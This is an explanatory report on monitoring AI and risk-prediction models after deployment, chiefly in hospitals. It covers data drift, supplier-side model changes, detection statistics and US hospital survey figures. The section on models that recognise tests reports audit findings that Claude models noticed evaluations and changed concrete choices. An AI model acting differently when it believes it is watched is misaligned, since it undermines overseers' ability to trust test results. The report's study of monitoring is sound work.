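Ma and colleagues also estimated how much of the change came from P(x) and how much from P(y|x). Between 2015 and 2023, changes in students' answers alone would have raised the average risk by 1.9 percentage points, but a weaker link between the answers and attempts lowered it by 1.0, leaving a rise of 0.9 points. Someone monitoring only the inputs would have expected about twice that increase.

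They then tested ways of updating the score with a limited number of new records. Refitting the whole model with 250 records lowered its AUROC by about 0.04 in every survey year, because those records typically contained only 19 to 27 students who reported an attempt. They also tested adding a single constant to every student's score (strictly, to the log odds), which doesn't change the ranking. This gave more accurate probabilities than refitting did in all 50 repetitions for every survey. In 2021, when the original score was already well calibrated, updating mostly added noise.

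This study is limited by its low response rate (35.4% of the 2023 sample) and by its use of self-reported attempts from the previous year, which means the score classified students and did not predict future attempts. However, Ma and colleagues cite a similar result from Simon and colleagues. Across about 13.1 million later health-care visits, a suicide-risk model kept both its ranking and its calibration, and redeveloping it every year brought no consistent benefit.

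A model can still rank cases well after the relationships it was fitted to have changed. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* compares intensive-care records from different periods between 2010 and 2020. After adjustment, 15 of 37 associations between patient characteristics and death differed significantly between periods. A model fitted to the earlier records still ranked later patients well because the changes partly cancelled out. Its only problem was that it overestimated the general level of risk. The paper calls this "level drift", which one constant can correct, as opposed to "structural drift", which requires a new model.

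The Australian model benefited from retraining, but its developers had tens of thousands of new visits a year, about 30% of which ended in admission. On a ward where 2% of patients deteriorate, 250 records would contain about five deteriorations, far too few for refitting. With a purchased model, the hospital's usual option is to change the alert threshold, which has the same effect on alarms as adding a constant to every score.

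### When staff and the tool change what is later recorded

People change how they work in response to a tool, which can make the original result less relevant. Nurses who find that only one alarm in seven is real may start answering alarms more slowly. The tool would still flag 80% of deteriorating patients, but fewer of them would get help in time. Nurses might also take extra blood pressure readings from patients who worry them, which would change the tool's inputs.

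Adaptation can also move a problem outside what the original test measured. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) cites a ride-hailing study by Mejia and Parker. Earlier research had found that drivers discriminated when they accepted or refused requests. After the platforms changed what drivers could see at that stage, Mejia and Parker found no discrimination there, but they did find it in cancellations after acceptance. Repeating only the original test would have missed this discrimination.

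The tool's own output can also distort the evidence, because when staff act on a correct alarm and prevent the deterioration, the alarm looks false in the records. In the ward described earlier, 100 out of 1,000 patients would deteriorate, and the tool raises 80 correct and 90 false alarms. If nurses act on the alarms and prevent 40 of the 80 deteriorations, the records will show 60 deteriorations, 40 of which had an alarm, so measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 67%. Only 40 of the 170 alarms precede a recorded deterioration, so the share of alarms that look correct falls from 47% to 24%.

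Retraining on these records would compound the mistake, since the model would count patients whom nurses rescued as never having been in danger. *Medical machine learning operations* describes validation as "paradoxical" for forecasting models that replace proper follow-up and diagnosis. It also warns about training data in which a model's own output serves as the correct answer. For diagnostic tools, a fairly simple remedy is to have clinicians label a small random sample of cases themselves. Forecasts are more difficult because nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the alarm. Rao and colleagues list such feedback loops between people and AI among the things that are hard to capture in monitoring.

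### When the supplier changes the model

The researchers in the ageing studies above kept a frozen copy of the model, but a hospital that uses a model over a network has no such copy. The supplier can train the model further, store its parameters at lower precision to save money (quantization), or rewrite the standing instructions that accompany every request. *Auditing a Moving Target* reports one of the most careful recent attempts to find out whether an audit's results still hold after such changes.

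In September 2025 and again a year later, Facchini had OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 decide how much to invest in a start-up. The business pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, gender and university varied. Each run submitted 216 founder profiles 25 times each, for a total of 5,400 requests. Both runs specified the same dated version of GPT-4.1 and used exactly the same prompts.

The overall pattern of nine measured biases differed between the two years (p = 0.005). In 2025, founders with French names received 0.30 standard deviations more than those with white American names, but in 2026 this advantage was gone. The premium for founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 standard deviations to 0.37. Another run five weeks later gave 0.38, so ordinary variation between runs probably does not explain the decrease.

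The evidence for each individual bias is weaker. None of the nine differences was significant on the strictest test after correction for multiple comparisons. The 2025 run also did not record which model had answered, and Facchini could not tell from the outside whether OpenAI had changed how it ran the model or had replaced it.

The changes were easier to see in the study's models from other suppliers. Of the four models tested in 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. All the replacements also favoured founders from elite universities, but the details of the bias changed. DeepSeek's older model gave funded founders from elite universities about €30,000 more than other funded founders. Its successor gave them only about €9,000 more, but the gap in how often the two groups were funded grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who relied on the old report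 would have looked for the bias in the amounts given rather than in who was funded.

A provider sometimes replaces a model soon after it is tested. On 8 October 2026, 24 days after Facchini tested Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The elite premium was 0.41 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Facchini's study can't show how common unannounced changes are. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 commercial model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They sent each service a single letter and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the first piece of its reply. A sudden, lasting shift in these probabilities suggested that the service had changed. They found 37 such shifts, an average of 0.86 a year for each service.

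Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose parameters anyone can download, so choosing an open model does not guarantee stability if another company runs it. None of the 19 OpenAI services had a suspected change. This does not contradict Facchini's result, because the tracking ended in December 2025 and GPT-4.1 could have changed later.

Chauvin and colleagues could not confirm their findings. They contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Some of the 37 reported changes may have been hardware or software changes with little practical effect, but the team set a high threshold for reporting a change, so it probably missed small ones.

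These studies build on two earlier ones. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions in March and June 2023 and found large differences between the two months in how the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. This became a well-known example of drift, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the versions were openly different. The experiment therefore shows that one product name can cover models that behave differently, not that a supplier secretly altered a fixed version. In 2024, Gao and colleagues developed a statistical test for services that are supposed to run the same model. It compares many answers to the same prompts from each service and checks whether both sets could have come from one source.

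A model's name is still a poor guide to which version is running. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the name "deepseek-chat" had covered ten releases in nineteen months. The paper examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model now answering requests was the one evaluated. A model's behavior can also depend on which service hosts it. Microsoft's Azure, by default, applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not. A hospital that tests a model on one service may therefore get different answers from another.

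A provider can let customers check whether a model is still the version they tested. Abraham and Bucknall note that Replicate, a hosting company, does this by labeling each version with a code calculated from its contents. Without such a check, a hospital depends on whatever notice of changes its contract requires.

### When a model can recognise a test

A conventional risk score gives the same result for the same readings, whether they come from a test file or a real patient. Some language models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use.

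Anthropic's safety tests of its Claude models look for signs that a model recognises it is being tested. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, reviewers found internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a concrete choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed as a result, or by how much. The objection is fair, because recognising a test does no harm if the model would have acted the same way anyway.

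If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, running more tests of the same kind won't help. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 tests. If those tests are a random sample of real situations, one can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful behaviour is below about 0.3%. But if the model recognised 900 of the tests and adjusted its behaviour, only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and they support a limit of about 3%. Even that limit is optimistic, since the tests it failed to recognise may not be typical of real use.

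Monitoring the model in use would help, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. A buyer can at least make its tests look more like ordinary use. For example, a hospital whose tool relies on a language model to read nurses' notes could test it on last month's real notes in their usual format. These would probably give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than a supplier's set of invented patients would.

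## How a system in use is monitored, and what monitoring can detect

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* separates monitoring methods that count errors, which require ground truth, from those that compare distributions of data, which do not.

Counting errors measures performance directly, but the hospital must know which patients deteriorated. Comparing distributions can start on the first day, although the changes it detects may not affect performance, according to a 2025 literature review.

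### Checks that need no outcomes

The simplest check is whether the data arrive. *Validation is not enough* uses missing values and late data as signs that working practices have changed. If a laboratory starts sending results two hours later, the hospital's tool may score patients on old blood tests. A daily count of late results would reveal the delay before anyone had recorded a case where the tool missed a patient's deterioration.

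Subtler changes require a comparison between current patients and those in the original data. Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI). Sort people into k groups, and let qⱼ be the share of group j in the original data and Pⱼ its share now:

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ), summed over the k groups.

Suppose half the patients in the original data were under 70. If that share is now 30% on the ward, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.17, and if it is 20%, the PSI is 0.42. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) reports a rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means a substantial change.

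A PSI of 0.42 would therefore set off an alarm. But if the tool catches 80% of deteriorations in both age groups, it still catches 80% overall. Conversely, the PSI would stay at zero if a new sepsis treatment made the tool's risk estimates wrong but left the patients' readings unchanged.

The rule of thumb also does not account for the number of patients. If the original data set is large, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly (k − 1)/m when a batch of m patients is divided into k groups. For ten groups and 50 patients, that is 0.18, so a small ward should not calculate PSI daily. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, drew 30 daily batches from unchanged census data, so every alarm was false. A PSI threshold of 0.2 produced alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 people, on about 12 days with 150 and on fewer than two with 200.

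The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test did better with small batches. It finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and calculates how often chance would produce a gap that large. In Singh's experiment, it gave a false alarm on less than one day in 30, on average, and detected the largest shift in age on up to 90% of days. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares many inputs at once, also gave few false alarms but hardly ever detected the shift. The experiment used one data set and default settings, so it is weak evidence for choosing a detector.

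Large batches cause the opposite problem. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 bank customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and the KS test rejects the hypothesis of no change (p = 0.0015), although few banks would rebuild a model over such a small change. One alternative is to measure how much the two distributions overlap. The overlap is 99.5% for these customers, but only 70% for the ward where the share of older patients rose from half to four-fifths.

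Even a large change inside a model may not affect its answers. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* with two public models that read chest X-rays. These models turn each image into a long list of numbers, then calculate their answers from that list. The team changed the lists in six ways that left every answer the same. A monitor that compared the lists raised an alarm for all six changes, while one that compared the answers raised none.

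The team also ran the reverse test, shifting the answers of two other models. The four larger shifts worsened the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The monitor on the answers detected all four, and the monitor on the internal lists detected none.

When the team artificially altered the images for the first two models, for instance by blurring or rotating them, the internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the answer monitor in 52%. The average change in predicted probabilities was the best guide to a worse Brier score but a poor guide to a loss of AUROC, so a hospital has to decide which kind of error matters before choosing what to monitor. A hospital that uses a model over a network can usually see only the inputs and answers, but the answers may be the more useful signal anyway.

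Newer methods are designed to raise an alarm only for harmful changes. The method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) looks for disagreement between plausible versions of a model. It has statistical guarantees under certain assumptions, although its detection rates varied between runs. Some assumptions are unavoidable, because no method of this kind can detect a change that appears only in the outcomes.

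### When outcomes are late, missing or altered

A ward usually learns within days whether a patient deteriorated, but a bank may have to wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaulted. If a model gives 100 customers an average default risk of 5%, the bank expects five defaults, but it can check that number only after the year ends and goes on lending in the meantime. An earlier outcome can serve as a substitute, such as readmission within 30 days in place of 90. But Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that the substitute may also become less reliable over time.

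Monitoring cannot fully measure a model's accuracy when some outcomes are never observed. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that a lender sees repayment only from applicants who received a loan. Suppose a model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 570 of them repay. The model was right for 95% of the applicants it approved, but its accuracy for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 57%, if all 400 refused applicants would have repaid, to 97%, if none would have. The lender can still measure the approval rate for each group of applicants, because that doesn't require repayment data.

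*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem, known as selective labels, in bail decisions. If a defendant stays in jail, nobody can observe what they would have done if released. After a cardiac arrest, care decisions can also make it impossible to know whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) proposes scoring a model in the usual way where the outcome is certain and against experts' judgements where it is not. This includes patients with uncertain outcomes in the evaluation, but the experts may share the mistaken beliefs that shaped the original decisions.

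Treatment can also change the outcome a tool predicted. On the ward described earlier, successful treatment lowered measured sensitivity from 80% to 67%. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated such effects in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When a tool raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and the share of correct alarms was off by about 65%.

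One remedy is to hide the tool's output for a random sample of patients and measure its accuracy on them. This gives an unbiased estimate, but it may deny those patients a useful warning. A hospital could instead track how many patients deteriorate overall, but that number also depends on the season, the staff and the available treatments.

Ansari and colleagues prefer to estimate how many bad outcomes treatment prevented and add them back:

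sensitivity = 1 − (deteriorations without an alarm) / (recorded deteriorations + prevented deteriorations).

The ward recorded 60 deteriorations, 20 of them without an alarm. If it correctly estimates that nurses prevented another 40, the formula gives 1 − 20/100, or 80%. If it estimates only 20, the formula gives 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The correction is therefore only as accurate as the estimate of how many deteriorations treatment prevented, and no test can rule out that an unrecorded difference between treated and untreated patients has distorted that estimate. The method also assumes one prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it would need adapting for a tool that recalculates its score throughout the day.

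If the tool affects care only through its alarms, the deterioration rate among patients without an alarm needs no correction. On this ward, that rate is 20 out of 830, or 2.4%, regardless of what the nurses do for patients with an alarm.

The opposite distortion is more dangerous because it makes a harmful tool look accurate. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors withhold treatment as a result, the patient's death appears to confirm the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can cause such harm while its measured performance stays good, and that a decline in discrimination after deployment may be a sign of benefit. A hospital therefore cannot determine from accuracy figures alone whether patients are better off.

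### How many cases a test needs

Dolin and colleagues distinguish between asking whether the tool's performance has fallen by more than a set tolerance since before deployment and asking whether it is now below a fixed minimum. To answer either question, the hospital needs enough scored cases, meaning cases where somebody has compared the tool's answer with the truth.

The usual calculation, which NIST's *Sample sizes required* derives from the normal approximation, depends on two kinds of mistake. Suppose the hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. For a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall, the number of cases is:

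n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 250.

At five scored cases a day, collecting 250 cases takes 50 days. Sensitivity takes longer to check because only patients who deteriorate count towards it. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% requires about 110 deteriorations, which means roughly 1,100 patients on a ward where 10% deteriorate and 5,500 where 2% do.

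When the sample is small, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that accuracy has not declined. If the tool is right in 45 of 50 cases, its measured accuracy is 90%, but the hospital can be 95% confident only that its true accuracy is above about 80%. With 225 correct out of 250, this lower limit rises to about 86%. The hospital should report the limit along with the average, because "no significant decline" may just mean that few cases were checked.

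Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a hospital runs a test every week at the 5% level and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 independent weeks is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. With ten indicators, it should expect 26 false alarms a year. Reducing the chance of a false alarm to about 0.1% per test would keep the yearly chance for one indicator near 5%, but each test would then need about 600 scored cases instead of 250.

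### Control charts and sequential tests

Manufacturers faced this problem long before AI. The classic Shewhart control chart plots a measurement at regular intervals and signals when a point falls more than three standard deviations from the measurement's usual level. If nothing has changed and the measurements follow a normal distribution, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 points, or about once in seven years of weekly checks.

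The price is slowness. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* warns that Shewhart charts are insensitive to small shifts, and that extra warning rules bring many more false alarms. It recommends charts that accumulate evidence over time. One of these, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, works as follows for a hospital that scores 35 cases a week:

- At 90% accuracy the hospital expects 3.5 errors a week, and at 85% it expects 5.25. The halfway point is about 4.4.
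- Each week it adds the number of errors to a running total and subtracts 4.4. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero.
- It investigates when the total passes a limit, here about 9.

If five successive weeks bring 5, 6, 4, 7 and 5 errors, no weekly count crosses the Shewhart limit, which is also close to 9, but the running total climbs to 5. According to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, subtracting the halfway point gives the fastest detection of the chosen shift among charts with the same average time between false alarms.

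A Shewhart chart needs 44 points on average to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation, while a CUSUM chart with a common setting needs about 10 and has similarly rare false alarms. A fall from 90% to 85% is roughly one standard deviation of the weekly figure here, so the CUSUM chart would detect it in about ten weeks, and the Shewhart chart might take most of a year.

A sequential test lets the hospital check the results after every case without increasing the risk of a false alarm. The test starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.85/0.90 for each correct answer and by 0.15/0.10 for each error, and raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. If accuracy is still 90%, the chance that the score reaches 20 is at most one in 20, no matter how long the test runs. If accuracy is 85% from the start, the alarm comes after about 250 cases on average.

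However, a long run of good performance pushes the score close to zero. If accuracy fell only after 1,000 cases at 90% accuracy, the sequential test would typically need more than 1,100 further cases to detect the drop. CUSUM avoids this by resetting, but it will eventually give a false alarm. CUSUM therefore suits a tool that may decline at any time, while a sequential test suits a trial period or the weeks after an update.

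Neither method corrects bad outcome data. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) adapts CUSUM to outcomes that treatment has changed, and warns that ignoring treatment can increase false alarms. It also simulates how too much trust in a model can delay detection. If doctors treat nearly everyone the model flags, the hospital has few untreated high-risk patients whose outcomes could show that the model is wrong.

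### Monitoring systems that write text

Suppose the hospital also uses a language model to summarise nursing notes. There is no single correct summary to compare with the output, and the model can produce different summaries of the same notes. The tests above work only after someone has turned each summary into a score.

The most direct way to monitor the summaries is for a nurse to read a random sample alongside the original notes. By reading five a day, the nurse would detect a fall in the share of acceptable summaries from 90% to 85% in about 50 days. Rare errors are harder to find. If one summary in 1,000 omits a serious allergy, the nurse will see such a case about once every 200 days. One participant in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues asked how human review should be combined with scoring by a second model.

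A second model can score every summary, but it makes mistakes too. Suppose it flags 10% of summaries as wrong. On a sample that nurses have also checked, it flags 80% of the bad summaries and 5% of the good ones. The true rate of bad summaries is then (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 6.7%. If an update makes the second model flag 8% of good summaries instead of 5%, it will flag about 13% of all summaries even though they are no worse. The hospital therefore has to keep measuring the second model's error rates against samples that nurses have checked.

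Radiologists have raised a similar concern about software that extracts diagnoses from written reports to check image-reading AI. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025), one says that "if you're going to monitor with that you have two variables". Badea and colleagues trained a second model to predict the size of an X-ray model's error on each image. For the two X-ray models tested, it explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error. They call their error predictor weak, and a language model that judges text may do much better, but a hospital would need to measure its accuracy in the setting where it will be used.

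Complaints are easy to collect and can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but they do not give an error rate. One radiologist interviewed by Chow and colleagues noted that users tend to click a feedback button more for errors than for normal results. If nurses report one error in ten, six complaints mean about 60 errors. If they become busier and report one in twenty, complaints halve even though the summaries have not improved. Nurses also cannot report omissions they don't notice.

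Logs show what people use a system for. Anthropic's Clio tool analyses conversations with its models and reports aggregated patterns, so analysts don't need to read individual conversations. A hospital with a similar tool might learn that doctors had started using the note summaries to write discharge letters, a use nobody had tested, but it would not learn whether the letters were correct. Tamkin and colleagues, whom Rao and colleagues cite, acknowledge that Clio cannot establish for certain what a user intended and that there is a trade-off between privacy and detail.

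Finally, the hospital can keep a fixed set of notes and rerun it on a schedule. This is the best way to detect that the supplier has changed the model, as the repeated test of GPT-4.1 described earlier did. Using the same notes also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose accuracy on 500 notes falls from 90% to 87%. With two separate sets of notes, chance could easily explain the difference (p ≈ 0.14). With the same notes, if 30 summaries went from good to bad and 15 went from bad to good, the difference is less likely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.04).

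A fixed test set cannot show that patients or the style of nursing notes have changed. It also loses its value if the supplier obtains it and tunes the model to it. The hospital should therefore keep the set private and continue to review new summaries.

### Thresholds and who acts on them

Monitoring counts as assurance only if somebody also acts when the results fall short of the claim. The hospital should decide who will act and at what point before it sees the results, because people who depend on a tool can usually find a reason to dismiss a month of bad results. The plan in this table uses invented thresholds.

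| Indicator | Threshold | Who decides | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late or missing blood results | More than 10% of patients in a day | Data manager | Investigate the laboratory connection |
| Deteriorations without an alarm | CUSUM passes its limit | Ward consultant | Restrict use: nurses no longer treat silence as reassurance |
| Errors on a fixed test set after an update | Significantly more than before | Head of clinical systems | Roll back to the previous version |
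| Sensitivity, corrected for treatment | Below 70% for two quarters | Medical director | Retire the tool |

The person responsible for monitoring a system needs the authority to act. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) recommends that companies and organisations using AI for high-stakes work make a senior member of staff accountable for risks after deployment, with a dedicated support team. Authority may not be enough when the tool is purchased. A hospital, for example, can roll back an update only if the supplier still offers the old version.

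A tolerance can also hide a slow decline. If the hospital allows sensitivity to fall by three percentage points a year and always compares it with the previous year's figure, sensitivity could drop from 80% to 70% in five years without triggering an alarm. The hospital can prevent this by setting a fixed minimum for sensitivity.

The right alarm threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed fault would do. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) discusses the view that monitoring should minimise people's exposure to a faulty model, not just estimate the model's average performance. On that view, an alarm that switches off a useful tool should require stronger evidence than one that only prompts a phone call to the laboratory.

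*Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* describes a laboratory that uses AI to find leukaemia cells that remain after treatment. The laboratory counts drift only when at least five samples deviate in the same direction on the same day. Over six months, 26 of 874 samples triggered individual alerts, but no day met this criterion. At about seven samples per working day, false alarms would be extremely rare, but even a fault that pushed half of all samples over the limit would meet the criterion on only 23% of days.

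*AEGIS*, a proposed system for overseeing medical AI that changes after approval, runs a KS test on each input. It flags minor drift when 30% to 70% of inputs have changed and major drift when more than 90% have. This would catch a general change in the patient population. But if a laboratory changed the units of one crucial blood test in a model with 20 inputs, only 5% of inputs would have changed, too few to be flagged. AEGIS also checks whether performance falls on new data, which could catch the mistake later, but a separate alarm for each crucial input would be faster.

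### Privacy, cost and small groups

Monitoring can compromise the privacy of the people it is meant to protect. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's conversations with AI would limit political freedom. Even with names removed, the times and details of activity can identify someone. They mention safeguards such as sharing only samples of usage data, using methods that protect privacy during sharing, and limiting usage monitoring to high-risk industries or businesses that deploy autonomous AI agents. A hospital can avoid part of the problem by scoring cases itself and sending the supplier only totals, although the supplier may need individual records to find the cause of a fault.

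Basic drift checks take little computing time. Once an X-ray model had produced its answers, Badea and colleagues needed between 0.02 and 6 milliseconds to calculate each monitoring signal for 200 cases. The greater demand is on staff time. If a clinician takes ten minutes to score a case, scoring five cases a day takes about 300 hours a year.

Dolin and colleagues suggest concentrating on the most informative cases, such as those where the model's predictions are least certain. This can reduce the work, but those cases are probably harder than average, so the tool will look worse than it is unless the hospital corrects for how it chose them or includes some random cases.

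Small groups of patients are the hardest to protect, because a model's good average performance can hide a decline in one group. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* followed a model that predicts emergency visits by cancer patients. Its overall AUROC fell from 0.80 in testing to 0.76 in use, but for Hispanic or Latino patients it fell from 0.81 to 0.71. The 95% interval for the 0.71 was 0.66 to 0.76, so the decline was probably real, but its size was uncertain.

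If a group makes up 5% of patients and the hospital scores five random cases a day, collecting 250 cases from that group takes 1,000 days. The hospital can shorten this by scoring a larger share of that group's cases or by pooling results with other hospitals that use the same version. Dolin and colleagues also propose searching for groups where errors have become more common, with a minimum group size to avoid singling out a handful of patients. This can find a group that nobody thought to check, but searching many groups makes a false alarm more likely, so the hospital should confirm any finding on new cases. Such checks also depend on good records, and one radiologist told Chow and colleagues that image data capture patients' demographics "quite poorly".

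## Surveys and interviews in hospitals: who keeps checking purchased models

US hospitals are the best-measured case of monitoring in practice, because a federally funded national survey covers it. Each year the American Hospital Association sends a questionnaire on information technology to the chief executive of every US hospital, member or not, and asks that the person who knows most about the subject fill it in. Since 2023 it has included questions about predictive models, such as who developed them and what share the hospital has evaluated on its own data.

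In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, analysed survey answers from 2,425 hospitals in 2023 and 2,080 in 2024. The share with predictive AI in their electronic record systems rose from 66% to 71%. More than nine in ten of these hospitals used it to predict risks for inpatients, as the deterioration tool does. In 2024, 80% of the hospitals using predictive AI had models from their record system's supplier, 52% had models from other suppliers and 50% had models they had developed themselves.

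Those three shares add up to 182%, so many hospitals have models from more than one source. This limits what the survey can show about purchased AI, because hospitals reported what share of all their models they had checked. A hospital that had checked the five models it built but none of the three it bought could truthfully answer "most".

### Why the same survey gives different figures

According to ONC, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated or monitored models after implementation in 2024, but only 58% did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% answered "don't know", which leaves about 3% that reported doing neither.

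Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same 2024 survey and found lower figures. They also counted how many of three checks (accuracy, bias, and monitoring after implementation) each hospital applied to most or all of its models.

| Finding for 2024 | Share | Hospitals counted | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
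| Monitored at least a few models | 79% | 1,587 with models in the record system | ONC |
| Monitored all or most models | 58% | The same 1,587 | ONC |
| Monitored all or most models | 53.3% | 1,752 with any predictive model | Everson and colleagues |
| Did all three checks for most models | 46.7% | The same 1,752 | Everson and colleagues |
| Did none of the three for most models | 32.6% | The same 1,752 | Everson and colleagues |

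The 58% and 53.3% figures differ mainly because Everson and colleagues included hospitals whose only models run outside the record system. These hospitals make up about a tenth of users and probably monitor less. As shares of all US hospitals, both results come to about 41% (58% of the 71% in ONC's count and 53.3% of the 76.3% in the wider count).

Both analyses appear to count "don't know" answers as hospitals that did not monitor most of their models. Excluding those answers would raise ONC's figure from 58% to 71%. If every hospital that answered "don't know" did monitor most of its models, the figure would be 76%. A "don't know" could mean that a clinical department monitors the models without telling the information technology staff, or that nobody monitors them.

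The 32.6% includes hospitals that checked only some of their models, although Everson and colleagues write that almost a third of hospitals followed none of the practices. In ONC's count, 82% of users had checked at least a few models for accuracy.

The most quoted figures come from the 2023 survey. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals*, found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked them for accuracy on local data and 44% had checked them for bias. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, a summary from Nong's university, concludes that fewer than half of hospitals evaluated their tools for bias. But ONC reports that in 2023, 63% of hospitals checked all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% did so for bias, while 80%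 checked at least a few for accuracy and 73% did so for bias. The 44% in Nong and colleagues' paper therefore almost certainly leaves out hospitals that had tested only some of their models for bias.

Writers also disagree about which hospitals the percentages describe. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, correctly gives them as shares of the hospitals that use predictive models. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026), a paper on evaluating health-care AI, treats all 2,425 hospitals in the survey as users, although only about 1,700 were. Hospitals that checked their models' accuracy make up about 40% of all hospitals.

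Hospitals checked more of their models in 2024 than in 2023. The share that tested all or most of them for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and for bias from 44% to 57%, while the share that tested any hardly changed. This suggests that hospitals already testing some of their models began testing more of them. ONC can't report a trend for monitoring because the question was new in 2024.

### Which hospitals check less

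The table uses ONC's breakdown by type of hospital to show the share of model users that did each check for all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Monitoring, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 62% |
| Rural | 57% | 60% | 51% |
| Urban | 65% | 75% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 48% |
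| Non-profit | 60% | 72% | 56% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 81% |
| Customer of the leading record-system supplier | 69% | 80% | 63% |
| Customer of another supplier | 53% | 52% | 49% |

The gap between independent hospitals and system members in the share checking accuracy grew from 22 to 35 percentage points in a year. Small rural hospitals are often independent, and ONC did not separate the effects of size, location and system membership.

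The high figures for for-profit hospitals may reflect how chains answer surveys more than how hospitals behave. In 2024, this group's figures for accuracy, bias and monitoring were 83%, 83% and 81%. They would be this similar if head offices gave the same answers for dozens of hospitals. In that case, the survey would have far fewer independent observations than its 2,080 responses.

Nong and colleagues found that local evaluation was more common in hospitals that had developed their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a system. Nong told McDill that hospitals with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf", which suppliers may have designed for very different patients. It is therefore plausible that the hospitals that most need to check a purchased model are the least likely to do so. This does not establish that buying a model makes a hospital less careful, because a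 hospital that employs people to build models also has people who can test them.

According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025), Nong's team suggested that a hospital might skip evaluation for reasons including cost, a lack of technical capacity or financial incentives, and a belief that nobody requires it. These are only possible explanations, since the survey has no question about hospitals' reasons.

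The Association of Health Care Journalists also reports that hospitals were less likely to evaluate models for billing and outpatient follow-up than models for clinical care. The survey recorded evaluation by hospital, not by model, so this presumably means that hospitals with billing or follow-up models did less checking overall. Billing was the fastest-growing use in ONC's figures, rising from 36% of users in 2023 to 61% in 2024.

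*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a separate analysis of the same surveys, found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. It is unlikely that so many hospitals lost track of their suppliers within a year. The increase is close to the 18% who did not know about monitoring, so it may come from respondents who ticked "don't know" throughout that part of the form. But a hospital that really does not know who developed its model has nobody to ask when the model changes.

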